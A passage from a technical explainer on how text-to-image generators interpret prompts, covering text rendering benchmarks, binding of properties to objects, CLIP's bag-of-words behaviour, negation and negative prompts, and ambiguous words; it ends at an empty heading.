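In September 2026, Gonzalez gave random numbers and strings to three newer generators (*When AI Refuses to Dream*, 2026). Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large behaved much as DALL-E 2 had. It produced photographs of definite but unrelated subjects, such as a container ship and a robotic bee in a snowy forest, and none contained text. It isn't clear whether the strings or the starting noise determined the subjects. Running one string with several seeds would help to tell, because if the same subject kept appearing, that would suggest the string determined it.

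Gemini 3 Pro Image and gpt-image-2 usually displayed or explained the input. The Gemini model responded to 763530653 with a picture of a brass house number on a weathered door. It put long strings on glowing computer screens and reproduced a UUID (a 36-character identifier) perfectly on a sleeve. The OpenAI model turned another UUID into an annotated diagram of the identifier's parts. When Gonzalez asked the Gemini model to take inspiration from a number, it returned no picture, only an explanation that the number was a date in computer format.

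There were exceptions, including 256 random characters that produced a mountain lake with a red canoe. But when a string appears intact on a sleeve, the system must have responded to more than loose associations with the string's pieces. Gonzalez suspects that part of these systems interprets the prompt before drawing starts. The text reply fits that explanation, but neither company has published enough to confirm it, and the trial was small and informal.

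### How well current systems render text

Two benchmarks now dominate this area. LongText-Bench measures how accurately a system reproduces longer passages, and CVTG-2K requires two to five separate pieces of text in scenes such as posters and street views. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) gives the following scores, where 1 is perfect.

| System | LongText-Bench, English | LongText-Bench, Chinese | CVTG-2K, words correct |
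|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 0.956 | 0.619 | 0.857 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.960 | 0.961 | 0.900 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.980 | 0.965 | 0.788 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-Pro | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.922 |

HiDream's developers compiled this table themselves, and small differences in it mean little. In *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026), SenseNova-U1.5 has the highest English scores, with 98.80% on LongText-Bench and 94.80% on CVTG-2K. These results don't cover ChatGPT Images 2.6.

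The best systems are mostly reliable on short text, though GPT Image 2 still gets about one word in ten wrong when it has to place several pieces of text. The scores also somewhat overstate how good the text looks. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) points out that LongText-Bench mainly uses OCR to check passages of under 100 characters, so text with visible flaws can still score well. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) found that errors got worse as the text got longer, with blurred letters, words cut off at the border and invented content. Many of these errors look like the layout errors that remained after Liu and colleagues changed the encoder.

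### What made the difference

Larger encoders helped, but they can't explain most of the progress. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested two other generators that use T5-XXL. PixArt-Alpha rendered 1.3% of words correctly and Stable Diffusion 3 rendered 21.8%, compared with 59.3% for FLUX.1-dev. All three use the same T5, so most of that difference probably comes from the image models and their training.

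Training pictures matter because a generator must learn what letters look like as well as which ones to use. Liu and colleagues found that their ByT5-XXL generator correctly interpreted prompts in Greek, Russian and Chinese but couldn't write "dog" in any of them, presumably because its training pictures contained so little text in those scripts.

Developers now train models specifically to spell accurately. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes training first on artificial images of text on plain backgrounds, then on real photographs containing text, and finally with rewards for pictures that OCR software can read correctly. The team also changed the encoder to read any text in quotation marks character by character, which is close to the remedy Liu and colleagues proposed. The team credits all of these measures, but how much each one contributed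 can't be determined from a finished model that combines them.

The case for native generation, in which one model handles both language and pictures, is weaker. HiDream's developers credit their single-model design, and their 8-billion-parameter version scores 0.979 on the English passages. But Janus-Pro, an earlier model that also combines the two tasks, scores only 0.019 in the same comparison, so a single model isn't enough to produce good text. It isn't necessary either, since Qwen-Image scores 0.943 with a separate encoder.

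Experiments have shown how the encoder affects spelling in open models, and the developers have described their training methods. For GPT Image 2 and the Nano Banana models, any explanation is an inference from those open systems. Their text may have improved because larger language models contain more information about spelling, because the companies trained on more pictures of text, or because of a design the companies haven't described.

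## Word order and which word describes which thing

The prompts "a white box on a black box" and "a black box on a white box" contain the same words in a different order. To draw either one correctly, a generator must give each box its own colour and put the right one on top. Researchers use the term "binding" for attaching each property or role in a prompt to the right object. A system that uses the words but ignores their order treats the prompt as a "bag of words" and puts the right box on top only by chance.

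### Why the embeddings need word order

Attention gives each region of the picture a weighted sum of the tokens' values, and the order of the terms doesn't change a sum. If each word has the same key and value wherever it appears, two prompts with the same words in different orders give every region the same result. With the same seed, they produce the same picture.

A text encoder can preserve word order by marking each embedding with its position. The image model then has to work out which words belong together. The encoder can do some of that work. If a prompt describes a white box and a black box, for example, it can mix "white" into the embedding of one "box" and "black" into the other. An image model that relies on this mixing will repeat the encoder's mistakes.

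Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, tested how much an image model can do without the mixing. They trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on 10,000 pictures of two coloured shapes, with captions such as "red triangle is above blue circle". In some of these, they replaced the language model with a fixed list of random numbers for each token, with or without position information.

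| Random embeddings | Right shapes | Right colour on each shape | Right spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| With position | 87.7% | 85.5% | 84.3% |
| Without position | 85.9% | 41.5% | 20.7% |

Without position information, each score is about half the one before it, as expected if the model picked at random which shape got which colour and then which shape went where. With position information, the image model learned to match colours and relations to the right shapes without help from a language model, at least for two shapes on a grey background.

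### Early evidence from CLIP

Much of the early research on binding tested how well CLIP matches captions with photographs, not the generators that use its text encoder. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had four experts write 400 pairs of captions for *Winoground*. The captions in each pair contain the same words in a different order, and each caption has its own photograph. For example, one photograph shows "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and the other shows plants surrounding a lightbulb.

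The model scores all four combinations of caption and photograph. It passes the text test if the right caption scores higher than the wrong one for each photograph, and the image test if the right photograph scores higher than the wrong one for each caption. A model that scored at random would pass each test 25% of the time. To pass the group test, a model must pass both, so the two correct combinations must score higher than the two wrong ones. Four of the 24 possible rankings meet this condition, so the chance level is 16.67%.

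| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.50% | 88.50% | 85.50% |
| Chance | 25.00% | 25.00% | 16.67% |
| CLIP | 30.75% | 10.50% | 8.00% |

A model can score below chance if it rates the same photograph higher whichever caption it receives, because it will then always fail the image test. Thrush and colleagues suspected that models did this when the two photographs came from the same series, where most models scored 0% on the group test.

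Winoground also tests more than word order. One caption, "it starts with Z and ends with A", describes a zebra, so a model could fail for reasons unrelated to binding. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more focused benchmark with over 50,000 cases. In the main tests, the model chooses between a correct caption and one with two objects or two properties swapped.

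CLIP chose the correct caption in 63% of the cases about relations, such as "the horse is eating the grass" against "the grass is eating the horse". It scored 62% on properties, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door". Guessing would give 50% on both. BLIP, another model trained on images and text, scored 88% on properties, so not all such models share this weakness.

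In another test, CLIP had to pick the original caption from a set that also contained four scrambled versions. It chose correctly 46% of the time on one collection of captions and 59% on another, compared with 20% for guessing. CLIP therefore does not ignore word order completely, and "bag of words" is an exaggeration if taken literally.

### Why matching captions gives little reason to learn order

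CLIP is trained to distinguish the right caption for an image from the others in the batch. Suppose the image is a photograph of a white box on a black box, and the other captions describe dogs and beaches. An encoder that ignores word order can still identify the right caption by the words "white", "black" and "box". The probability P of the right caption can approach 1, so the loss, −ln P, can approach 0.

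If the batch also contains "a black box on a white box", the encoder has to give both captions the same score. P is then at most 0.5, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Only batches like this one push the encoder to use word order, and ordinary captions rarely produce them.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked whether models need word order to match captions with images. They scrambled the words within each caption in two standard collections and tested several models. Most lost only a little accuracy.

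They then trained CLIP further with a swapped version of each caption in the batch, along with photographs that closely resembled the right one. Its score rose from 63% to 81% on relations and from 62% to 71% on properties. On the two tests with scrambled captions, it rose from 46% to 86% and from 59% to 91%. These gains support the explanation, although some of them may have come from training on examples that resembled the tests. The smaller gain on properties suggests that a missing incentive is not the whole problem.

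### What CLIP's text embeddings contain

A model can fail to match captions to images because its text encoder has lost the structure of the sentence, or because the text embedding contains that structure in a form that does not line up with the image embedding. The difference matters for image generators, which use CLIP's text encoder without its image encoder.

In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) used text alone to look for information lost in encoding. They trained a model to reconstruct captions, which ranged from single objects to several interacting ones, from the single summary embedding that CLIP produces for each caption. Reconstruction from CLIP's embeddings fell short on relations between objects, which property belonged to which object, counting and negation. Some other encoders did much better.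 Encoders whose captions were easier to recover also tended to match captions with images more accurately, so Kamath and colleagues concluded that recoverable information is necessary but not sufficient for good matching.

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, viewed the text encoder more favourably. They confirmed that CLIP could barely tell correct captions from swapped ones, with accuracies of 56%, 51% and 50% on three sets of artificial scenes. They then trained simple probes on the text embeddings. For a caption such as "blue cylinder and red cube", a probe had to identify the colour of the cube, even though that combination of colour and object was absent from its training data.

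The text probes were right 99% to 100% of the time, while guessing would be right 25% of the time on one set and about 12% on the others. As a control, the researchers trained an encoder to register properties without linking them to objects. Probes on its text embeddings still reached 85%. A high probe score is therefore weaker evidence of binding than it looks, and the relevant evidence is the gap between 85% and nearly 100%.

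Koishigarina and colleagues also improved CLIP's matching without changing either encoder. They multiplied each text embedding by a matrix A before comparing it with the image:

score = f_image · (A f_text)

The matrix A was learned from captions with swapped properties. Multiplying by a matrix can't restore information that the embedding has lost, so the gain means that the embedding already contained at least some information about which property belongs to which object.

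The two studies used the embedding for tasks of different difficulty. Naming one of eight colours in a short caption is much easier than reconstructing a whole sentence about several objects, so CLIP may keep simple bindings and lose more complicated ones.

Even these results are only indirect evidence about image generators. Both studies examined the summary embedding, but Stable Diffusion's image model also receives an embedding for every token and learns its own way of using them. It can inherit only those weaknesses that come from information the text embeddings lack or make hard to use, so it may not share CLIP's difficulty in comparing text with images.

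### Removing context from the embeddings

Spingarn and colleagues tested image generators directly in the experiment with stripped embeddings described earlier. They also tried two versions with less information than the one that keeps each word's general meaning and position. The first averaged each token separately across all positions, so it could not distinguish "housework" from "workhouse", which both consist of the tokens "house" and "work". The second averaged the tokens of each word together but still ignored the word's position in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the judge rated the stripped version no worse than the normal one. GenEval is a benchmark of short prompts about objects, colours, numbers and positions, while DPG uses long, detailed descriptions.

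| Model | Benchmark | Tokens only | Whole words | Words and positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | GenEval | 43.9% | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | GenEval | 52.9% | 59.0% | 73.7% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | GenEval | 33.4% | 44.0% | 66.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | DPG | 9.2% | 16.6% | 47.2% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | DPG | 10.7% | 19.4% | 57.0% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | DPG | 7.1% | 13.8% | 41.5% |

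Including position information made no difference for Stable Diffusion 3 on GenEval, probably because many of those prompts describe one object or one kind of object. On long prompts, which have many objects and properties to keep apart, it roughly tripled the score for all three models. Embeddings without position information did worse on long prompts than on short ones. On DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, embeddings with position information scored between 54% and 63%.

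The judge had to answer that neither picture was clearly better if the two were similar or both were poor, so a pair could count as "no worse" in these percentages even if both pictures put the colours on the wrong objects. A second automatic judge, Qwen3, agreed with the first on 70% of about 300,000 pairs.

GenEval's own scoring avoids this problem because it checks each picture separately against the prompt. The scores below compare normal embeddings with those that keep only words and positions. "Binding" means giving each of two objects its own colour.

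| Model | Embeddings | Two objects | Position | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Normal | 82.6% | 27.8% | 52.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Stripped | 77.5% | 23.8% | 49.8% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | Normal | 90.4% | 31.6% | 54.8% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | Stripped | 88.8% | 36.3% | 55.1% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | Normal | 92.7% | 62.4% | 66.8% |
| FLUX.2 Klein | Stripped | 58.9% | 55.8% | 49.5% |

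FLUX.1 fails the binding test almost half the time, whether or not its embeddings contain context from the rest of the sentence. Stable Diffusion 3 shows nearly the same pattern. Since removing this context barely changes the failure rate, most binding errors in both systems seem to arise in the image model rather than the text encoder.

Spingarn and colleagues also examined FLUX.1's attention while it drew "a photo of a green backpack left to a yellow suitcase" from stripped embeddings. Early on, the attention to "green" was spread over the whole picture. As the objects took shape, it concentrated on the backpack, although the embedding of "green" contained nothing about a backpack. This shows how an image model could bind a colour to an object without relying on the encoder, though one example can't establish how often this happens.

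The finding that transformers need little context does not apply equally to all of them. FLUX.2 has the best scores with normal embeddings, but replacing these with context-free averages lowers its binding score by 17 points and removes its whole advantage over FLUX.1. Its image model seems to use context from its language model, Qwen3. The averages may also be a poorer substitute for Qwen3's embeddings than for T5's, which would exaggerate the effect.

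### What the stripped embeddings cannot tell

With stripped embeddings, the older U-Net models produced pictures that didn't match their prompts at all and looked as though they came from the same narrow range. A loss of binding alone wouldn't explain this, because a model that had lost only binding should still draw a white box and a black box, perhaps with the wrong one on top. Averaged embeddings may be too unlike the embeddings these models were trained on.

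The earlier comparison of a U-Net and a transformer with the same T5 encoder is more informative. Spingarn and colleagues gave both models 30 million parameters and trained them on 10,000 tiny pictures of two coloured shapes. The transformer did much better, which supports the idea that transformers are better at working out sentence structure, although both models were far smaller than any commercial generator.

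Prompts that ask for written text are an exception. On DrawBench's text category, the judge rated the stripped versions no worse in only 27% of comparisons for Stable Diffusion 3, 37% for FLUX.1 and 24% for FLUX.2. An encoder gives "cat" in quotation marks a different embedding from unquoted "cat". That difference can lead the image model to write the word instead of drawing the animal, and averaging removes it.

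None of the test categories dealt with ambiguous words. This gap matters because averaging a word's embedding over unrelated sentences also mixes its meanings. The stripped embedding of "pool" would combine the water and billiards meanings in roughly the proportions found in the captions. An image model might recover the intended meaning from the other words, but good results with coloured objects don't show that it can.

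The encoder still matters for binding. The generator in the refiner experiment by Ma and colleagues also used a diffusion transformer, but it still did better when LLaMA3's embeddings could exchange information in both directions. An image model that can make up for missing context can still benefit when the encoder supplies that context in a form it can easily use.

### How one word can carry the whole relation

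Wang, Fan and Pan traced how their small transformers turned "above" or "left of" into a position in the picture. They examined attention heads, the separate attention calculations that run in parallel within each layer.

With random embeddings, the image model used two main heads. From the first step, before any shapes were visible, one head used the relation word to mark the part of the canvas where the first object belonged. For "above", its attention was strongest at the top and faded towards the bottom. The other head became active later and linked each marked area to the right shape word. When the researchers blocked the first head's access to relation words, accuracy on relations fell from 67% to 33%. Blocking the second head's access to the shape words lowered accuracy on shapes from 90% to 76%.

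With T5, the image model took its information from different words. Hiding the relation word from the image model made little difference, but hiding the second shape word, such as "circle" in "red square is above blue circle", lowered accuracy on shapes, binding and relations by 50%. T5 had already mixed the relation into the embedding of "circle", so the image model could get both the object and its position from that one token.

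The researchers confirmed this by editing that one embedding. From many captions, they estimated the list of numbers that each relation adds to the second shape word. In "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they changed the embedding of "square" like this:

new embedding = old embedding − lower left + 3 × lower right

The shapes moved to match the new relation and kept their colours. The rest of the prompt and the image model stayed the same, so this is a good example of the narrow repair test described earlier.

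The T5 generator was sensitive to small changes in wording because it read everything from one word. The table gives accuracy on spatial relations for the largest models, trained on captions of the first kind.

| Form of the caption | Random | CLIP | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red square is above blue circle | 84.3% | 75.9% | 80.8% |
| red square is above **the** blue circle | 86.2% | 78.2% | 49.8% |
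| **the** red square is above **the** blue circle | 83.3% | 79.4% | 52.9% |
| red square above blue circle | 82.3% | 76.2% | 60.8% |

Adding "the" before the second object lowered the T5 generator's score by 31 points, although its colour binding rose from 82.0% to 89.4%. This shifted the embedding of "circle" in a direction that resembled those of some relations, and the image model used this shift to position the shapes.

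This failure counts as an inherited weakness because it appears with T5 and not with the other encoders. However, the training captions never had "the" before a shape, so the image model could not learn that the shift was meaningless. Ordinary captions would have given it millions of examples of "the". Mixing the relation into an object word also doesn't always cause the problem, since the CLIP generator relied mainly on the second shape word too, and adding "the" did not make it worse.

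The researchers then examined PixArt-Sigma, an existing generator that uses T5. It had some success placing objects for only 8 of 30 pairs. For its best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information came from the relation word and some from the nouns. This model therefore combined the two methods, and relied on the relation word more than the small T5 models did.

The two 2026 studies lead to opposite advice. Wang, Fan and Pan suggest that the encoder could be the bottleneck for spatial relations, so improving it may matter more than changing the image model. Spingarn and colleagues suggest that developers could use much simpler embeddings and let the image model handle sentence structure. For Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, Spingarn and colleagues' view has better support because it rests on tests of those models. The results for FLUX.2 are closer to Wang, Fan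 and Pan's view, since much of that model's improvement in binding depends on contextual embeddings.

### Current binding scores

In 2026, Spingarn and colleagues tested FLUX.2 Klein and Stable Diffusion 3 on GenEval, a benchmark from 2023. FLUX.2 Klein scored 66.8% on binding, compared with 52.0% for Stable Diffusion 3, but it still failed on about one picture in three. On position, it scored 62.4%, compared with 27.8% for Stable Diffusion 3. The models differ in their encoders, image models and training, so the comparison can't show which change helped most.

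A prompt with several requirements is harder than any of these scores suggests. "A white box on a black box" requires both binding and position. If FLUX.2's successes on the two were independent, it would get both right in about 42% of pictures (0.668 × 0.624 = 0.417). The true figure could be higher, because both tests require the model to draw two objects, and a picture that passes one has already met that condition for the other.

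It could also be lower, if one demand interferes with another. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey of such failures, argue that this is common. They measure interference with the ratio

ρ = actual success rate / success rate if the demands were independent

In their hypothetical example, a model meets each of three demands 70% of the time. If the demands were independent, it would meet all three 34.3% of the time (0.7³). A ratio of 0.58 would reduce this to about 20%.

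Vatsa and colleagues also argue that attention, which uses continuous weights, is badly suited to strict logical requirements, and that larger models alone will not solve the problem. FLUX.2's higher scores show that binding can improve a good deal in a model that still uses attention, but not whether it can become fully reliable. The tested version of FLUX.2 has only 4 billion parameters and produced 512 × 512 pixel images, and the tests included no closed products such as GPT Image or Nano Banana, so 66.8% may not be the limit of current systems.

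## Negation

A user who asks for "a room with no elephant" may get a room with an elephant in it. Captions with the word "elephant" usually accompany pictures of elephants, so the word is a strong cue for a particular shape and colour. The word "no" has no appearance of its own, so it can only help by changing what the generator does with "elephant".

The attention formula makes negation harder. Softmax weights are always positive, so a region of the picture that attends to "elephant" adds that token's value and can't subtract it. For "no" to cancel the elephant by itself, its value would have to point away from elephants in one prompt and away from hats in another, such as "a man with no hat". One fixed embedding can't do both, so some layer in the encoder or the image model has to combine "no" with the noun. Even CLIP's left-to-right encoder can pass information from "no" to "elephant",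 because "no" comes first.

Captions give a model little opportunity to learn negation. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined LAION-400M, a collection of 414 million captioned pictures that developers have used to train public versions of CLIP. Only 0.70% of the captions contained a negation, and it often had nothing to do with the picture, as when a caption for a rib recipe promised that the cook would "NOT fail". Vatsa and colleagues report rates of about 0.4% to 2.5% for other collections. People describe what a picture shows and have no reason to mention what it lacks. Image models also learn from such captions, so the shortage can affect both the text encoder and the image model.

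### Objects, properties and relations

A prompt can exclude an object, a property or a relation. Almost any room satisfies "a room with no elephant". An image of "a bird that is not flying" must still show a bird, and an image of "a cup that is not to the left of a plate" must show both objects in a different arrangement, so a generator can't satisfy these two prompts by leaving out the objects they name.

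*NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven versions of open generators on properties and relations, using 4,800 prompts. Detection software first checked that every named object was present, so a picture without a bench failed the prompt "a non-wooden bench". The table compares prompts with one positive statement to prompts with one negated statement.

| Category | Negated example | Change in accuracy |
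|---|---|---|
| Colour | a non-red cup | −53.7 points |
| Material | a non-glass cup | −17.0 points |
| Size | the backpack is not bigger than the parking meter | −16.6 points |
| Direction | the backpack is not above the parking meter | −14.6 points |
| Distance | the backpack is not far from the parking meter | −2.6 points |
| Depth | the backpack is not in front of the parking meter | +2.3 points |

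With negation, accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. A generator that ignored "non-red" would draw a cup in some ordinary colour and probably pass more often than that. The low score therefore suggests that mentioning red makes a red cup more likely, although the researchers didn't test prompts with no colour, which would have settled the matter. The gain on depth probably doesn't reflect skill, because when the scoring software couldn't tell which object was in front, it passed the negated statement and failed the positive one.

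Nine of the eleven generators did worse on negated statements than on positive ones. FLUX.2-dev, for example, fell from 76.3% to 42.6%. The exceptions were two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the original of which rose from 36.1% to 44.1%. A model that often fails to draw a requested property will also often fail to draw a forbidden one, so its score on negated statements can overstate how well it understands negation.

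### Negation in language models

Language models had a similar problem with text alone. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added words such as "not" to fill-in-the-blank statements and compared the answers. BERT, a Google model trained to fill gaps in text, completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the negated statement. On the largest set of facts, the larger version of BERT kept its top answer after negation in 45.0% of cases, and one version of ELMo, an older model, did so in 89.4%.

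The "misprimed" probes put a misleading word before a statement that BERT had completed correctly. For example, BERT completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". When the added word was a plausible wrong answer, accuracy dropped by 30 to 100 points, depending on the set of facts. Naming something made BERT more likely to give it as the answer, even when the sentence gave no reason to choose it. Similarly, naming an elephant in a prompt can lead an image generator to draw one.

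Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text, so they trained a new BERT on artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negated sentences, such as "x is good" and "x is not bad". It memorised about 90% of them but got only about 20% of new ones right. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it scored 100%. This suggests that adding more negation to the training text may not be enough if the model still learns by filling gaps. However, the model did just as badly on new positive sentences, so the experiment doesn't isolate negation.

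Current language models still make the error. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that eight models had answered correctly and inserted a negation. For example, a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" is any city other than Madrid. Averaged over the question sets, the rate at which models repeated their original answer ranged from 37% to 71%. It was 52.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

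The researchers traced the cause in several open models. Negation weakened the attention heads that retrieve the original answer ("Madrid") and strengthened other parts that promote a substitute of the same kind ("Paris"). If the model strongly favoured the original answer, the suppression could be too weak. The same models may do better on ordinary requests, because people rarely ask what is not the capital of a country, and a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. Even so, negation remains a problem for language models as well as image models.

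### Matching pictures with negated captions

The problem is worse in CLIP. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark with about 79,000 examples. In one task, a model chooses the correct description of a picture from four options. Most CLIP-type models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

On one set of photographs, CLIP scored 82% when the right answer stated what was present and 3% when it stated what was absent. A score so far below chance suggests a consistent mistake. For a photograph with a dog and no cat, where the right answer might be "This image does not include a cat", models often chose the sentence that said there was no dog, presumably because the word "dog" matched the picture. CLIP's embeddings of "a dog" and "no dog" were almost indistinguishable.

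Increasing the text-and-image model from 86 million to 632 million parameters (counting the image encoder) didn't help it handle negation. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, tested 20 models that answer questions about pictures and found that performance on negated questions first got worse and then improved as model size increased.

### Commercial and open generators

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, compared open generators with three commercial ones. They paired each negated prompt with a positive version, such as a rural road with an ambulance and the same road without one. Automatic judges rated how clearly the concept appeared in each picture, from 0 to 1, and the score was the difference:

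sensitivity = presence with the positive prompt − presence with the negated prompt

A generator that always draws the concept when asked to and never when told not to would score 1. On the same 1,200 prompt pairs, GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, the first Nano Banana model, led the open models by a similar margin on a smaller set, while Midjourney v7 did no better than the open models.

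These scores are too low to read as success rates because CLIP, one of the three judges, gave nearly the same rating to both pictures in a pair, which pulls the score towards zero. In a separate check, human annotators still saw the forbidden concept in 87.3% of the pictures that FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image made from negated prompts. The annotators didn't rate the commercial systems, so the evidence that they are better comes only from the automatic judges.

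The OpenAI and Google models could be ahead because they use one model for language and pictures, because they were trained better, or because a language model rewrites prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" to describe a bare desk. Among open models that combine the two tasks, Janus-Pro-7B scored highest on single negated statements in the test by Elfatairy and colleagues, at 54.8%. But it scored only 55.2% on positive statements, so part of its advantage on negation may come from drawing named properties less reliably. Neither study tested ChatGPT Images 2.6 or Nano Banana 2.

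The open models in the study by Gautam and colleagues responded most to opposites, such as "dirty" instead of "clean", and least to "no" or "not". Models can learn from captions what an opposite looks like. All three had the most trouble with negated relations.

### Is the weakness inherited?

Results from the four tests of inheritance are mixed. The weakness appears in language models on their own, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5, which belong to the same families as some image generators' encoders. It also appears in CLIP's summary embeddings, though these may still contain usable information. Gautam and colleagues cite work by Sammani and colleagues that found a direction in CLIP's embedding space corresponding to negation.

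Park, Lee and colleagues trained CLIP's text encoder further on 229,000 pictures with accurate negated captions, then swapped it into existing generators without retraining the image model. On 107 negated prompts, the share of successful pictures rose from 29.5% to 44.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 30.8% to 42.1% for SDXL. This is direct evidence that the encoder contributes to the failure, although more than half the pictures still failed.

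That experiment used mPLUG, a model that answers questions about pictures, to judge the images. Elfatairy and colleagues later found that mPLUG's judgments agreed poorly with people's. They also tried the new encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and accuracy on single negated statements barely changed, from 44.1% to 44.3%. The two runs used different guidance strengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. Their results may also differ from the earlier experiment's because they tested only properties and relations, while much of the encoder's extra training concerned absent objects.

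*Negation without Confusion* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2026) handles negation by editing the prompt's embedding. For "a bakery with no bread", a language model writes one set of descriptions that feature bread and another of a bakery without it. The method finds the main direction in each set's embeddings, then edits the prompt's embedding to remove what fits the descriptions with bread and keep what fits those without. This raised FLUX.1's score on excluded objects from 0.661 to 0.842, on a scale from 0 to 1.

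The image model was unchanged, so it could already draw many of these scenes when given suitable embeddings. But the repair also added information, because the language model described what a bakery without bread looks like. Another method, which changes attention inside the image model, raised the score to 0.826. Since changing the embeddings and changing the image model's attention help about equally, the repair doesn't show that the encoder is the only cause.

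The encoder is therefore part of the problem in CLIP-based generators. In newer systems, the evidence doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the encoder and how much from the image model. Even if an encoder represented "not red" perfectly, the image model would still need to learn what to draw in response.

### How a negative prompt works

Some generators let the user list unwanted things in a separate field, called the negative prompt. It relies on the formula given earlier for amplifying a prompt's influence, known as classifier-free guidance. During training, developers blank out some captions so that the network also learns to work without a prompt. A negative prompt takes the place of the empty one:

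v = v_negative + w(v_prompt − v_negative) = w × v_prompt − (w − 1) × v_negative

When w is above 1, the second term is subtracted, so each step moves the picture away from whatever the negative prompt describes.

Suppose each estimate has only two numbers, the push towards a scene and the push towards an object. (The actual v points from picture to noise, so its signs would be reversed, but the calculation is the same.) With invented values and w = 5, the results are:

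| Prompt | Negative prompt | From the prompt | From the negative or empty prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a room with no elephant | Empty | (0.9, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.1) | (3.7, 2.6) |
| a room | Empty | (1.0, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) | (4.2, 0.1) |
| a room | elephant | (1.0, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9) | (4.2, −3.1) |
| a bakery | Empty | (1.0, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.1) | (4.2, 3.1) |
| a bakery | bread | (1.0, 0.7) | (0.6, 0.9) | (2.6, −0.1) |

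In the first row, guidance amplifies the elephant along with the room. Leaving out the word "elephant" is enough to avoid one, and a negative prompt pushes the image further away from it. The bakery is a more useful example because the generator adds bread to the scene even when the prompt doesn't mention any.

Negative prompts work because the formula does the subtraction. The model only has to link the words "elephant" or "bread" to what they look like, which it can learn from ordinary captions. For the same reason, the negative prompt should contain "elephant" and not "no elephant". If the model ignored "no", the two would have the same effect, but if it interpreted "no" correctly, "no elephant" would steer the image towards elephants.

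In the bakery example, removing the bread also weakens the bakery, from 4.2 to 2.6, because the two concepts overlap. The overlap is greater for relations. To avoid a cup on the left of a plate, the negative prompt has to mention the cup and the plate. If both estimates push towards the cup with strength c, the result is wc − (w − 1)c = c, so guidance no longer strengthens the cup. A negative prompt also applies to the whole picture. If it contains "red", a request for a red cup beside a bowl of another colour may not produce the red cup. Vatsa and colleagues warn that negative prompts don't guarantee absence.

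The formula also needs two estimates per step. The negative prompt has no effect when w is 1, and fast models that run the network only once per step, such as FLUX.1 Schnell, have no second estimate to replace. The attention method tested on FLUX.1 is one way to avoid this limitation.

Negative prompts remain common in software for open diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion and Qwen-Image, and Midjourney v7 has a "--no" setting for the same purpose. In a closed product without such a setting, the user has to say in the prompt itself what to leave out.

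## Words with several meanings

The word "bat" can mean a flying mammal or a wooden club, and each meaning is called a sense. Linguists call "bat" a homonym because these senses are unrelated. A polysemous word, such as "mouth" (of a person or a river), has related senses. Research on image generators often ignores the distinction, and some papers call "bat" polysemous.

When a prompt contains a word with several meanings, the generator may use the context to draw the intended one. It may also draw the more common meaning even though the context points to the other, or draw both in one picture, which researchers call homonym duplication. A person who reads "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium" might imagine an animal or a club, but not both.

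### How context can settle the sense

Attention should move the embedding of an ambiguous word towards the sense that fits its neighbours. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, this time for "animal" and "sports equipment", and each word's query, key and value equal its embedding. Let "bat" be (1, 1), "vampire" (2, 0) and "baseball" (0, 2).

In "a vampire bat", the score of "bat" with itself is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2, and its score with "vampire" is 1×2 + 1×0 = 2. The scores are equal, so each word gets a weight of 0.5. The new embedding of "bat" is therefore 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1.5, 0.5). In "a baseball bat", the same calculation gives "bat" the embedding (0.5, 1.5).

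"A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" contains clues to both senses of "bat". If "flying" is (2, 0) and "baseball" is (0, 2), an encoder that reads in both directions gives "bat", "flying" and "baseball" a weight of one third each, and "bat" stays at (1, 1). In a left-to-right encoder such as CLIP, "bat" also stays at (1, 1), because both clues come after it. Either way, the embedding of "bat" favours neither sense, and the image model has to determine the sense from the other words or from the noise.

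### One role for each word

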